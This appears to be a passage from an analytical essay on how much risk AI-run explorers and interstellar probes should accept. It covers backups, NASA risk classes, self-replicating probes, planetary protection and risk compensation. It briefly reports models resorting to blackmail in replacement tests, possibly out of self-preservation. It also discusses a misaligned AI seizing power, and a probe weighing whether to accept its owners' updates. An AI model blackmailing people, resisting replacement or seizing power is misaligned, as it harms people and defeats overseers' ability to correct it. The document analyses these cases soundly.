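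Sending changes works best for an AI that learns by writing notes. If it learns by adjusting its weights, a small lesson may slightly alter billions of numbers, and the list of changes can be nearly as long as the full set of weights. It could send a written summary instead, but a summary of how to drive on loose gravel may leave out most of the skill. Each batch of changes also builds on earlier ones, so if one arrives damaged, the people at home may be unable to use later batches until the probe resends it, and the probe may be lost before then.

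### When help is years away

A probe's signals keep travelling after it is destroyed, so delay alone doesn't erase what it has already sent. But delay makes faults much harder to fix. On 18 November 2026 Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, where sending a question and getting an answer takes two days. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that four days earlier an antenna in Australia had stopped receiving data from Voyager 1, although the radio signal that normally carries the data still came through. NASA suspects a fault in the onboard computer that prepares data for sending, and says finding the cause could take weeks or longer.

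An AI with this fault would still be running and learning, but its backup would have stopped updating. It might not find out until someone on Earth noticed and told it, at least two days later.

If a probe is lost near the nearest star, about 4.2 light-years away, the news takes 4.2 years to reach Earth. The owners could start the AI from its backup the same day, but it would be on Earth. A spare probe ready to launch and able to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than anything yet built, would need 42 years to get there. Its first report would take another 4.2 years to come back, so about 50 years would pass between the loss and the first new data. At Voyager's speed, the journey alone would take over 70,000 years.

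The owners may also mistake silence for a loss. If they restore the AI and then hear from the original, they have two instances with different memories.

The cost of loss, L, can include the wait for a replacement. This example uses the earlier illustrative values of 10 for a successful trip and 1 for running it. A new body adds 3 to L, each year without an explorer adds 1, and the AI's software is equally well backed up in every case. If the owners can replace the vehicle within a year, L is 4 and the highest acceptable probability of loss is 64%. If replacement takes 50 years, L is 53 and the limit drops to 14%. If the probe also holds experience worth 100 that it has had no chance to send, the limit is 5.5%.

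An AI probe should generally become more careful as it travels outward, because more of what it knows exists only on board and its body gets harder to replace. Near the end of its working life, it should become less careful, because it has few missions left to lose and may already have sent its findings home.

### One expensive spacecraft or sixteen cheap ones

Every NASA probe has copies of its software on Earth, but the agency still accepts far more risk with some probes than with others. Its current rules, *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads* (NASA, 2024), sort robotic missions into four classes by how much risk the agency will tolerate.

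| Class | Tolerance for risk | Priority | Complexity | Planned main mission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest | Very high | Very high | Over 5 years | High |
| B | Low | High | High | 3 to 5 years | Medium to high |
| C | Moderate | Medium | Medium | 1 to 3 years | Medium |
| D | High | Low | Medium to low | Under 1 year | Medium to low |

NASA weighs these considerations together, so a two-month mission could still be Class A. The head of the NASA directorate that sponsors the mission chooses the class, and may also consider whether the mission could be flown again. Engineers on a Class A mission must make the spacecraft tolerate any fault that would stop it from meeting its objectives. For Class D, NASA requires this only for critical risks that could injure people or cause collateral damage. The rules on orbital debris, nuclear material and the contamination of other worlds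 are the same for every class.

Unlike the limit for Autosub3, NASA's risk classes don't specify a probability of loss. NASA slides say that for Class A the agency accepts enormous risks to cost and schedule to push technical risk close to zero. They also describe the differences between classes as more psychological and cultural than quantitative. Leitner and Hyde's *Modernizing NASA’s Risk Classification System* traces the system to a time when every new NASA mission was one of a kind. Extreme caution made sense for a unique machine because losing it was so costly, but the same habits can be wasteful when a factory can build another.

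TROPICS was a Class D mission that used a set of small satellites to watch storms. New Space Economy's *The Good, The Bad, and The Ugly… “Class D” Payload Explained* (2022) describes how one rocket failure destroyed the first two satellites. NASA launched four more on two other rockets the next year, and the mission went ahead. The failure destroyed a third of the satellites, but it would have ended a mission that had only one.

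NASA had tried this approach on a larger scale. In 1992 its administrator, Daniel Goldin, introduced a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", under which the agency built smaller spacecraft quickly and accepted that more of them might fail. *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010) counts 16 missions under the policy, of which ten succeeded and six failed. Nine of the first ten succeeded, but four out of five failed in 1999, and the policy fell out of favour. One of that year's losses was Mars Climate Orbiter, which flew too close to Mars because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

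Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reports that Goldin gave a Senate panel a much better figure that year, saying that NASA had launched 146 payloads in eight years and that all but ten missions had succeeded. That figure covers the whole agency, so it is weak evidence about the policy. He also admitted that he had "pushed too hard" and stretched the system too thin.

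Ward, an Air Force officer who wanted the military to adopt similar methods, argues that success per dollar matters more than success per attempt. NASA's 16 small missions together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission, and ten of them succeeded. If the large mission has a 95% chance of success, the small ones are the better buy when each success is worth more than about a tenth of the large mission's. Small missions easily meet that threshold for some purposes, but ten brief visits to asteroids can't replace 13 years of measurements at Saturn.

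Ward's case also depends on his claim that there is no limit to the number of attempts, which is nearly true in Earth orbit. But if the journey takes 42 years, few of the people who launched the first probe would be around for the second attempt. The owners would have to send the cheap probes together, so they could not learn from each failure before building the next probe.

The cluster of failures in 1999 is harder to interpret. If each mission had an independent 6-in-16 chance of failing, four or more of a given five would fail about 7% of the time, so the cluster could be bad luck, especially since people noticed it only afterwards. Ward takes it as evidence that the method wasn't to blame, because a flawed method should have produced failures evenly. But a policy can get worse as managers push it harder. Ward himself cites the historian Howard McCurdy, who found that missions went badly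 when their leaders cut cost and schedule faster than they simplified the spacecraft. Pressure from the top is a shared cause of failure, and building more probes under the same pressure doesn't remove it.

The operators of NEAR, one of the successful missions, took their biggest risk at the end. NEAR wasn't designed to land, but they brought it down onto the surface of the asteroid Eros, and it survived. They had almost nothing left to lose by then, whereas trying this on arrival would have risked the whole mission.

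### The helicopter and the rover

NASA's rules also allow the parts of one mission to have different risk classes if their objectives are distinct. The agency took a similar approach on Mars with the rover Perseverance and the small helicopter it carried, Ingenuity. The rover cost $2.7 billion, according to Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet*. Ingenuity cost about $85 million and weighed 1.8 kilograms. It tested whether a helicopter could fly in the thin Martian air, and the rover's main objectives didn't depend on the result.

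This let the helicopter's engineers take chances that nobody would have taken with the rover. They used a processor designed for mobile phones, which was much faster than the radiation-resistant computers on most spacecraft but less proven in space. They planned up to five flights within about a month in 2021, but the helicopter made 72 over nearly three years. After the first few flights achieved what NASA had built it to do, the operators sent it on longer flights over rougher ground to scout for the rover. In January 2024 it came down over smooth sand ripples with too few visible features for its navigation camera to track, and the landing broke its rotor blades.

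Losing the Ingenuity helicopter did relatively little harm. It had sent its pictures and flight data to the rover by radio, so few findings were lost with it. The rover had also kept well away during flights, since a cheap machine isn't expendable if it may crash into an expensive one. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) describes how the rover now works out its location using the processor in the helicopter's old base station, which is still aboard.

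An AI explorer could divide the risk in the same way, by keeping its main computer and memory in a well-protected vehicle and sending small machines into the caves. If it lost one of these machines, it would also lose any data the machine hadn't yet transmitted, but none of its own memories.

### Who decides what a Mars rover may risk

Perseverance makes many of its own decisions because a signal from Earth takes 4 to 24 minutes to reach it. NASA reported in December 2025 that the rover had driven more than 90% of its distance autonomously. Its navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, compares routes, and checks the ground under each wheel separately. People mark areas it must stay inside or avoid. On 11 October 2026 it passed the distance record for driving on another world, with 45.22 km, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.

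Since October 2023, Perseverance's planning software has also adjusted the day's schedule to current conditions and to how long each task really takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). This has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

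In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave a language model part of the Perseverance rover's route planning, which human specialists had always done. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude chose. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the procedure. Claude studied images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued and revised its work, then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables.

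The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. They adjusted it in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where they had ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen. Sand is a serious danger to a rover. Perseverance's predecessor Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

Claude ran on Earth, so it had nothing of its own at stake, and its copies and backups made no difference to how much danger was acceptable. The rover was at risk, and people decided how much risk to take. They checked Claude's route and chose to send it, and they set the limits for the rover's own software. Verma describes how the team loosened two of these limits after thousands of simulations, letting the rover tilt further and pass closer to obstacles. Losing the rover would still have been just as serious,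 but the simulations had shown that a steeper tilt was less dangerous than previously assumed.

People on Earth can check a Mars rover's next drive and redraw its keep-out areas because Mars is near enough for daily planning. They couldn't do this in time for a probe halfway to another star.

### Probes that build more probes

If replacements from home take half a century, a probe could carry the means to make its own. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine might build a copy of itself. Suppose a constructor can build anything from a description. Given a description of itself, it builds a second constructor, but the new one has no description and can't build a third. Von Neumann solved this by using the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and a separate device copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy in the new machine.

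Building a self-replicating probe has proved much harder than showing that it is possible. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, note that robots have so far copied themselves only by assembling prefabricated parts. A probe would have to mine its materials from asteroids or moons and adapt its design to whatever it found. Computing hardware might be especially difficult to make. A probe that carries three spare computers and can make everything else could build three more probes, but those would have no spare computers and so couldn't copy themselves.

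The physicist Frank Tipler saw that a civilisation using self-replicating probes would have to pay only for the first one, since that probe's descendants would build the rest from local material. In 1980 he used this to argue that humans are probably alone in the galaxy. He reasoned that any civilisation capable of interstellar travel could build such probes, and that they would reach every star within about 300 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Since nobody has seen one here, he concluded that probably no civilisation has built them.

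The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that the machines would be too dangerous to build. A probe that keeps copying itself has no natural stopping point, and about 120 doublings would turn a single 260-tonne probe into as much mass as all the stars in the galaxy. Sagan and Newman thought that any sensible civilisation would refuse to build such probes and would destroy any it found. Their reply holds only if every civilisation is sensible, since one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. But Tipler's argument also depends on a large assumption, that the probes would keep copying themselves reliably for hundreds of millions of years. Designers might try to avoid the danger by making each probe stop after a few copies, but they would then have to trust every descendant to follow the rule.

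For one probe weighing its own safety, it matters a great deal how many others there are. Let s be the probability that a probe survives long enough to reproduce, and k the number of new probes that each survivor sends out. The fleet grows on average only if

s × k > 1

If half the probes survive and each survivor sends out three more, every generation is 1.5 times as large as the last. If each survivor sends out only two, the average size of a generation stays the same, and the line will eventually die out by chance.

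A growing average doesn't guarantee survival either. Call the chance that a line descended from one probe eventually dies out q. This happens if the probe is lost first, or if it reproduces and the lines of all its k copies die out:

q = (1 − s) + s × q^k

When s is one half and k is 3, q is about 62%. The table shows how q changes with the number of probes on their way, if their risks are independent.

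| Probes on their way | Chance that the line dies out | Chance after losing one of them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 100% | 38 points |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 5 | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 points |

The first self-replicating probe is precious, even though it is designed to have millions of descendants. Once there are ten probes, losing one hardly affects the line's chance of survival, unless they all share a flaw copied from the first.

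How boldly a probe should behave also depends on how many other probes there are. Suppose a riskier strategy, such as mining a rich but dangerous ring of debris, cuts a probe's chance of survival from 50% to 30% but lets each survivor build six copies instead of three. The fleet then grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation instead of 1.5, but a line that starts with one bold probe has a 76% chance of dying out, compared with 62% for a careful one. The first probe should therefore be careful. Once 20 probes are on their way, even the bold strategy has only about a 0.4% chance of ending the line, so later generations can choose faster growth.

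However, a large fleet doesn't make each probe expendable in its own system. If a million probes are spread over a million star systems, each is the only one in its system. Losing one barely shrinks the fleet, but that system stays unexplored until a neighbouring probe learns of the loss and sends a replacement, which could take half a century. An AI that cares only about spreading the fleet might take risks readily, while one that wants to find out what is in its own system should be nearly as careful as if it were the only probe anywhere. The second kind can take more risks if it builds a companion in the same system before going anywhere dangerous.

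### What an interstellar mind would decide alone

Hein and Baxter divide AI probes by how much they would have to work out for themselves. The simplest, which they call an Explorer, would carry out a planned study of a system that astronomers had already examined from afar. When something unexpected happens, today's probes usually enter a safe mode and wait for orders. At Alpha Centauri that wait would last more than eight years, so even an Explorer would have to handle faults and decide which of its smaller probes to help first.

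A Philosopher would also choose what to study, form hypotheses and test them, and perhaps build replicas for other stars. A Founder would prepare a place for people to live, and might have to raise the first children born there. An Ambassador would deal with any intelligent beings it met. Hein and Baxter list withdrawing and self-destruction among its possible responses to hostile beings, since a captured probe might reveal where Earth is. An AI that accepted a backup at home as a substitute would lose less by destroying itself, but nobody at home could advise it on whether the danger was real.

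The AI would also have to decide how to divide itself. Hein and Baxter consider a design in which the main probe does the difficult thinking and directs simpler ones. This saves computing hardware, but the expedition depends on the main probe. Spreading the computing among many probes would be more reliable, provided the probes could make the extra computers on the spot.

Those computers might be large. Hein and Baxter assumed that the AI would need as much computing power as a simulation of a human brain, and estimated that a probe carrying it would weigh about 260 tonnes in the 2050s. Most of that mass is solar panels and radiators to get rid of heat. The estimate is very uncertain, and a capable AI may need far less computing power. But a backup is useful at the star only if a machine there can run it, and that machine has to travel there or be built there.

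Hein and Baxter expect the AI to be switched off between the stars, where there is no sunlight to power it. It would have no new experience to lose during those decades, so its memories would match those of its backup at home until it arrived. A simpler system would have to respond to trouble on the way, though, and cosmic rays could damage the AI's stored memory. In Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", which Hein and Baxter discuss, an AI on a 10,000-year voyage loses so much of its memory that it forgets its mission, and only a last-resort backup on board lets it continue. A second copy on board may therefore be more useful to such a distant probe than a perfect one on Earth.

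If the equipment at the star survives, the AI could travel by radio. Hein and Baxter describe a "traveling AI" that explores a system and then transmits a copy of itself home or to a probe at another star. People on Earth could also send a newer AI to take over an old probe. Both would need a very good transmitter. If the data rate is proportional to the strength of the received signal, Voyager's equipment could send about one bit every four hours from the nearest star.

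If an update arrived, the probe would have to decide whether to accept it. The message would be over four years old, and its senders might no longer share the aims of the people who launched the probe. Accepting it would give the probe's only working body to a different mind. The probe could ask whether the order was genuine, but the answer would take more than eight years to arrive.

If the owners set a maximum acceptable probability of loss before launch, as the director did for Autosub3, it would soon be out of date. The right limit would depend on how much the probe had sent home, how many of its companions were still working and whether it could build a replacement, and only the probe would know all three. The owners would do better to tell the AI how much they value the science, the machines and the years of waiting, and let it work out the limit, though they would then have to trust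 it to value its own survival fairly.

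## Dangers to others when the explorer has little to lose

A human pilot probably cares about her passengers, but even if she didn't, fear for her own life would keep her, and them, out of a thunderstorm. An AI pilot that was backed up that morning lacks this reason to turn back, because a technician can restart it the day after a crash. The storm is still just as likely to kill the passengers.

The formula for the decision to go has so far counted only what the explorer and its owners lose. Let X be the harm that a wreck does to everybody else, in the same units as V and L. The highest acceptable probability of loss becomes

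(V − C) / (V + L + X)

Suppose the trench dive passes over a colony of animals that live nowhere else, and a wrecked vehicle would leak oil on them. The harm to the animals, X, is 75, and the other values are the same as before: V is 10, C is 1, and L is 5 for a backed-up AI in a cheap body. With a 20% chance of loss, the AI and its owners expect to gain 6 from the dive, but including the harm to the animals turns that into an expected net loss of 9. The highest acceptable chance of loss is 60% if only the AI and its owners are counted, and 10% if the animals are counted too.

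An explorer may also count the harm to others at less than its full weight. The table shows how the limit changes.

| Weight given to harm to others | No backup (L = 1,000) | Recent backup (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 60% |
| One tenth | 0.9% | 40% |
| Half | 0.9% | 17% |
| Full | 0.8% | 10% |

An explorer without a backup is so careful of itself that it behaves almost the same whether it cares fully about the animals or not at all. Once it has a backup, its behavior depends almost entirely on how much it cares about others. Years of safe dives without a backup are therefore poor evidence of how the explorer will treat others after it gets one.

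An explorer's fear for itself protects others only from dangers it shares with them. A lander can touch down perfectly on Mars and still leave bacteria there. If r is the chance of such harm on any trip, whether or not the explorer survives, and X is the size of the harm, the explorer should also subtract rX from the value of going.

### Rules for worlds that may hold life

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying Earth's organisms to other worlds or bringing alien ones back. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination in both directions. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a voluntary standard to help them comply. According to COSPAR, the standard protects the scientific search for life and the Earth, but not other worlds for their own sake. If bacteria from a lander wiped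 out life on Mars, then under the standard, the loss to science would count but the loss to the Martian organisms would not. Anyone who estimates X has to decide whether to count both losses.

The current standard, COSPAR (2026), allows an ordinary Mars lander up to 500,000 bacterial spores. A lander looking for living things must either have no more than about 30 spores on its surfaces or have sampling equipment that is equally clean. A mission to an icy world such as Jupiter's moon Europa must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that, within 1,000 years, it will bring a living organism to a place warmer than −28 °C, the lowest temperature at which Earth life might multiply.

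The 1-in-10,000 limit on contamination risk is over 300 times as strict as NASA's 1-in-30 threshold for losing a crew on the first Artemis landings. If a mission gains 9 after costs, this limit implies an X of 90,000. But the limit may also reflect what engineers can achieve cheaply, as some of NASA's crew limits did. The European Space Agency estimates that planetary protection took less than 1% of its total costs for spacecraft orbiting Mars or icy worlds, and up to about 5% for Mars landers (Cowing, 2026, *Testing The Hypothesis, 'Planetary Protection Is Expensive' From The ESA Perspective*).

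The rules for Mars are now changing. In the Hebrew article *לקראת משימות מאוישות*, Blizovsky (2026) describes a directive from NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, to replace detailed cleanliness requirements with risk models, starting from a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission. Missions that look for life would keep the existing requirements. In *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, Cowing (2026) reports that COSPAR's expert panel endorsed a similar option for Mars on 29 September, alongside the existing rules. The option covers 50 years and still needed final approval.

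A model could let engineers concentrate on the most likely routes of contamination. But nobody can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 before launch the way a technician can check a spore count with a swab. If the model underestimated the risk by a factor of 40, as the estimates before the first shuttle flight did, the true risk would be 1 in 250.

The organisms may also differ from the ones in the model. *Fungal Spores From NASA Cleanrooms Survive Simulated Mars and Space Travel Conditions* (Oxford, 2026) describes tests on 27 strains of fungus from the rooms where NASA assembled its Perseverance mission. Spores of one species survived each simulated hazard of the journey and of Mars, and only the combination of extreme cold and high radiation killed them. Cleaning methods mostly target bacteria. The study's leader said the result didn't make contamination likely.

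### Spacecraft that NASA destroyed on purpose

In September 2003, NASA sent its Galileo spacecraft into Jupiter after 14 years in space. JPL explains that Galileo had almost run out of propellant, and without it the operators could no longer have steered the spacecraft. Galileo might eventually have hit Europa, where it had found signs of an ocean under the ice.

NASA sent Cassini into Saturn in 2017 for similar reasons. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team decided against crashing it into the rings because they couldn't rule out a fragment someday reaching the moons Titan or Enceladus. They also rejected a permanent orbit, since Titan's gravity might one day throw the spacecraft into a moon that could support life. *Why the Cassini Mission to Saturn Must End in a Fiery Dive* says that NASA chose this ending in 2010, when it was still largely hypothetical that microbes had survived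 on the spacecraft or that the moons were habitable. Later discoveries at Enceladus strengthened the case.

In both cases the operators had to act while they could still steer the spacecraft. An explorer that wanted to last as long as possible would have used its remaining propellant to keep going and then drifted out of control. An AI that accepted its copy on Earth as a substitute would have had much less reason to resist the operators. It could also have welcomed the last few months, when Cassini made 22 passes between Saturn and its rings and collected data that NASA's *Grand Finale Overview* calls "too risky to obtain earlier in the mission".

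Under COSPAR's standard, a spacecraft bringing samples home must not return to the Earth or the Moon if the container may be leaking and nobody can sterilise what is inside. With an uncrewed probe, this would mean losing the samples and the machine. Astronauts in the same position would have a strong motive to insist that the seal was probably intact, because their own return would depend on it.

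People also make contamination more likely. Technicians baked some of Perseverance's parts at 110 to 200 °C to kill microbes, but astronauts can't be sterilized this way. COSPAR accepts that a crew on Mars can't keep all its activities inside closed systems, and wants robots to examine unfamiliar sites before people go there. So an AI explorer may reduce contamination just by going in a person's place, whether or not it has a backup.

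### A sealed lake on Earth

Lake Vostok lies under nearly four kilometres of Antarctic ice, which has probably cut it off from the air for millions of years. Russian drillers reached it in February 2012 through a hole kept open with kerosene and Freon. Lake water rose into the hole and froze there, in contact with the drilling fluid. Some of the researchers later reported DNA from an unknown bacterium, but others suspected contamination. In 2013 an American team drilled into another Antarctic lake, Whillans, using hot water that they had filtered and treated with ultraviolet light. They found living microbes, and there was much less doubt about where these came from.

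Suppose the owners of ten cheap probes want to explore a lake like Vostok. If one gets stuck and leaks battery acid, they can restore its AI and send another probe, but they can't undo the contamination. Because losing a probe costs them little, they have a reason to start before they have worked out how to clean the probes. The harm falls on scientists who might have sampled the lake later with better methods and who have no say in the decision.

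### Recklessness and panic

An agent with little to lose may be more dangerous to others because nothing frightens it, or less dangerous because frightened agents do a great deal of harm. A diver who runs short of air, for example, may pull the regulator from a companion's mouth. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots could be more restrained than soldiers, because a robot that isn't sure whether somebody is an enemy doesn't have to shoot first to save itself. The models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's replacement tests may have acted partly to save themselves, and a reliable backup might have weakened that motive.

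Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different situations. An explorer's self-concern protects other people when the same accident would harm them too, but endangers them when the explorer can save itself only by harming them. A backup weakens self-concern in both situations, so it makes the shared dive more dangerous and the leaking sample container less so.

Neither argument shows that an AI which accepts its own loss will care about anyone else's. An explorer that is indifferent to the people on Earth has no reason of its own to stay away if it is carrying a leaking container. If it values its return at 5, it will come home unless somebody offers it more than 5 to stay out. It is still better than an explorer that values its return at 1,000, because the owners can persuade it to stay out with a much smaller offer. But they have to think of making the offer, and an explorer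 that cared about people on Earth might stay away without one.

An AI might also treat others as it treats itself. If it has learned that losing an instance matters little because another can take over, it might apply the same reasoning to a human diver, who has no backup. This would be a mistake of fact as much as of values, and designers could test for it before sending the AI anywhere with people.

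### What people do when they feel safer

Economists call the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss moral hazard. Risk compensation is the tendency to behave more dangerously when better protected. Researchers have long studied both in drivers, and the findings are disputed.

The economist Sam Peltzman started much of the argument with *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices in cars. Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses to the devices, and the safety features buyers would have wanted anyway, had cancelled virtually all of this benefit. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died, but his comparison between states didn't show this shift.

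Later work has mostly found smaller effects. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used records of seat belt use in each state. It found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that they made drivers careless. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of cyclists. Eighteen found no sign that helmets were linked to greater risk-taking, and the only two that clearly supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

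A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s is better evidence for risk compensation. Over three years, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them. Observers riding as ordinary passengers noticed that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and left less room behind the car ahead.

Liability laws are a closer parallel to the explorer's case, because they change what a driver pays for hurting somebody else. Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in a 2003 working paper that no-fault laws, which limit this liability, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. But David Loughran found no significant effect of such laws on fatal accidents in a 2001 study for RAND, a research institute.

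People sometimes become less careful when they have less to lose, but the effect is often small and may be absent. This is only mildly reassuring about AI. A seat belt roughly halves a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash, while the backup in the example reduces the loss by 99.5%. Drivers also act largely from habit, whereas an AI that calculates how much risk to accept will take all the extra risk its new limit allows. Some of the older models that Zhao and colleagues tested already acted much more often on ambiguous requests when they could undo the action.

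### Making harm to others count

The simplest remedy is to include X in the decision, using an estimate from someone who doesn't profit from the mission. Otherwise owners, like the explorer, may leave it out because the harm would fall on others. The Outer Space Treaty partly addresses this by making each state responsible for its private companies' activities in space and requiring it to authorise and continually supervise them.

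Limiting the risk of each mission is not enough if copies make it easy to send many missions. A thousand missions to Mars, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of contaminating it, have a 9.5% chance of contaminating it at least once. A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this. If everyone who sends probes to Mars had to share a total risk of 1 in 1,000, ten such missions would use it up, and an operator who wanted to send more would have to make each one cleaner. Dividing the total between countries would be difficult.

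Each mission also needs a person accountable for the harm it might do. COSPAR wants one member of any crew on Mars to have primary responsibility for planetary protection. For an uncrewed mission, this could be someone at home who has the authority to call it off and could lose their career for ignoring a warning. Accountability seems to have helped at the Munich taxi company, where accidents fell after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. Punishing a restored AI for what a lost instance did would probably achieve less.

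### Would risk-averse AIs be more careful?

Forethought's proposal to make AIs risk-averse is meant instead to protect people from an AI that ends up with the wrong goals and might try to seize power. If such an AI is risk-neutral about resources such as money and computing power, and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, people might have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With the utility function described earlier and α at 0.01, it would settle for a 51% chance of $394. Forethought puts the cost at about 10 cents a day.

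This would make an explorer careful only with its resources, not with its instances or anybody else. An instance that cares only about its own pay might have a small reason to protect itself, since it would lose its future wages if it were wrecked. But if it cares equally about the pay of every instance with the same weights, it loses nothing as long as the owners start a replacement and pay that instead. Wages therefore give the least protection when an explorer already treats its copies as itself. The owners could also reward it for taking risks with their vehicles, much as hedge funds pay cautious traders to gamble with the fund's money.

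The proposal suits an AI with many copies in one respect. Some risk-averse agents would start to judge gambles by their average outcome if they knew that a thousand copies faced similar, independent gambles. An AI with Forethought's preferred utility function would not, because if it would refuse one of the gambles, it would also refuse the whole set.

Making an explorer risk-averse about harm to others would restrain it more directly, but could go too far. An AI this cautious about harming life on Europa might refuse every landing, no matter how clean the vehicle was. Forethought warns that an AI that cares only about human welfare, and is very risk-averse about it, might even try to wipe out humanity to rule out a small chance of something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies to constrain any such concern with rules, laws and human instructions.

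Owners could use the proposal to protect others by making the AI lose resources if it harms them. Suppose an explorer's vehicle has a one-in-five chance of leaking oil on the colony, and the explorer forfeits a $500 deposit if it does. A risk-neutral AI would pay up to $100 to avoid this risk, while Forethought's would pay up to about $342. The deposit would deter the AI even if it cared nothing about the animals or its own survival. But the deposit works only if the AI expects somebody to discover the leak, which may never happen at the bottom of a trench.
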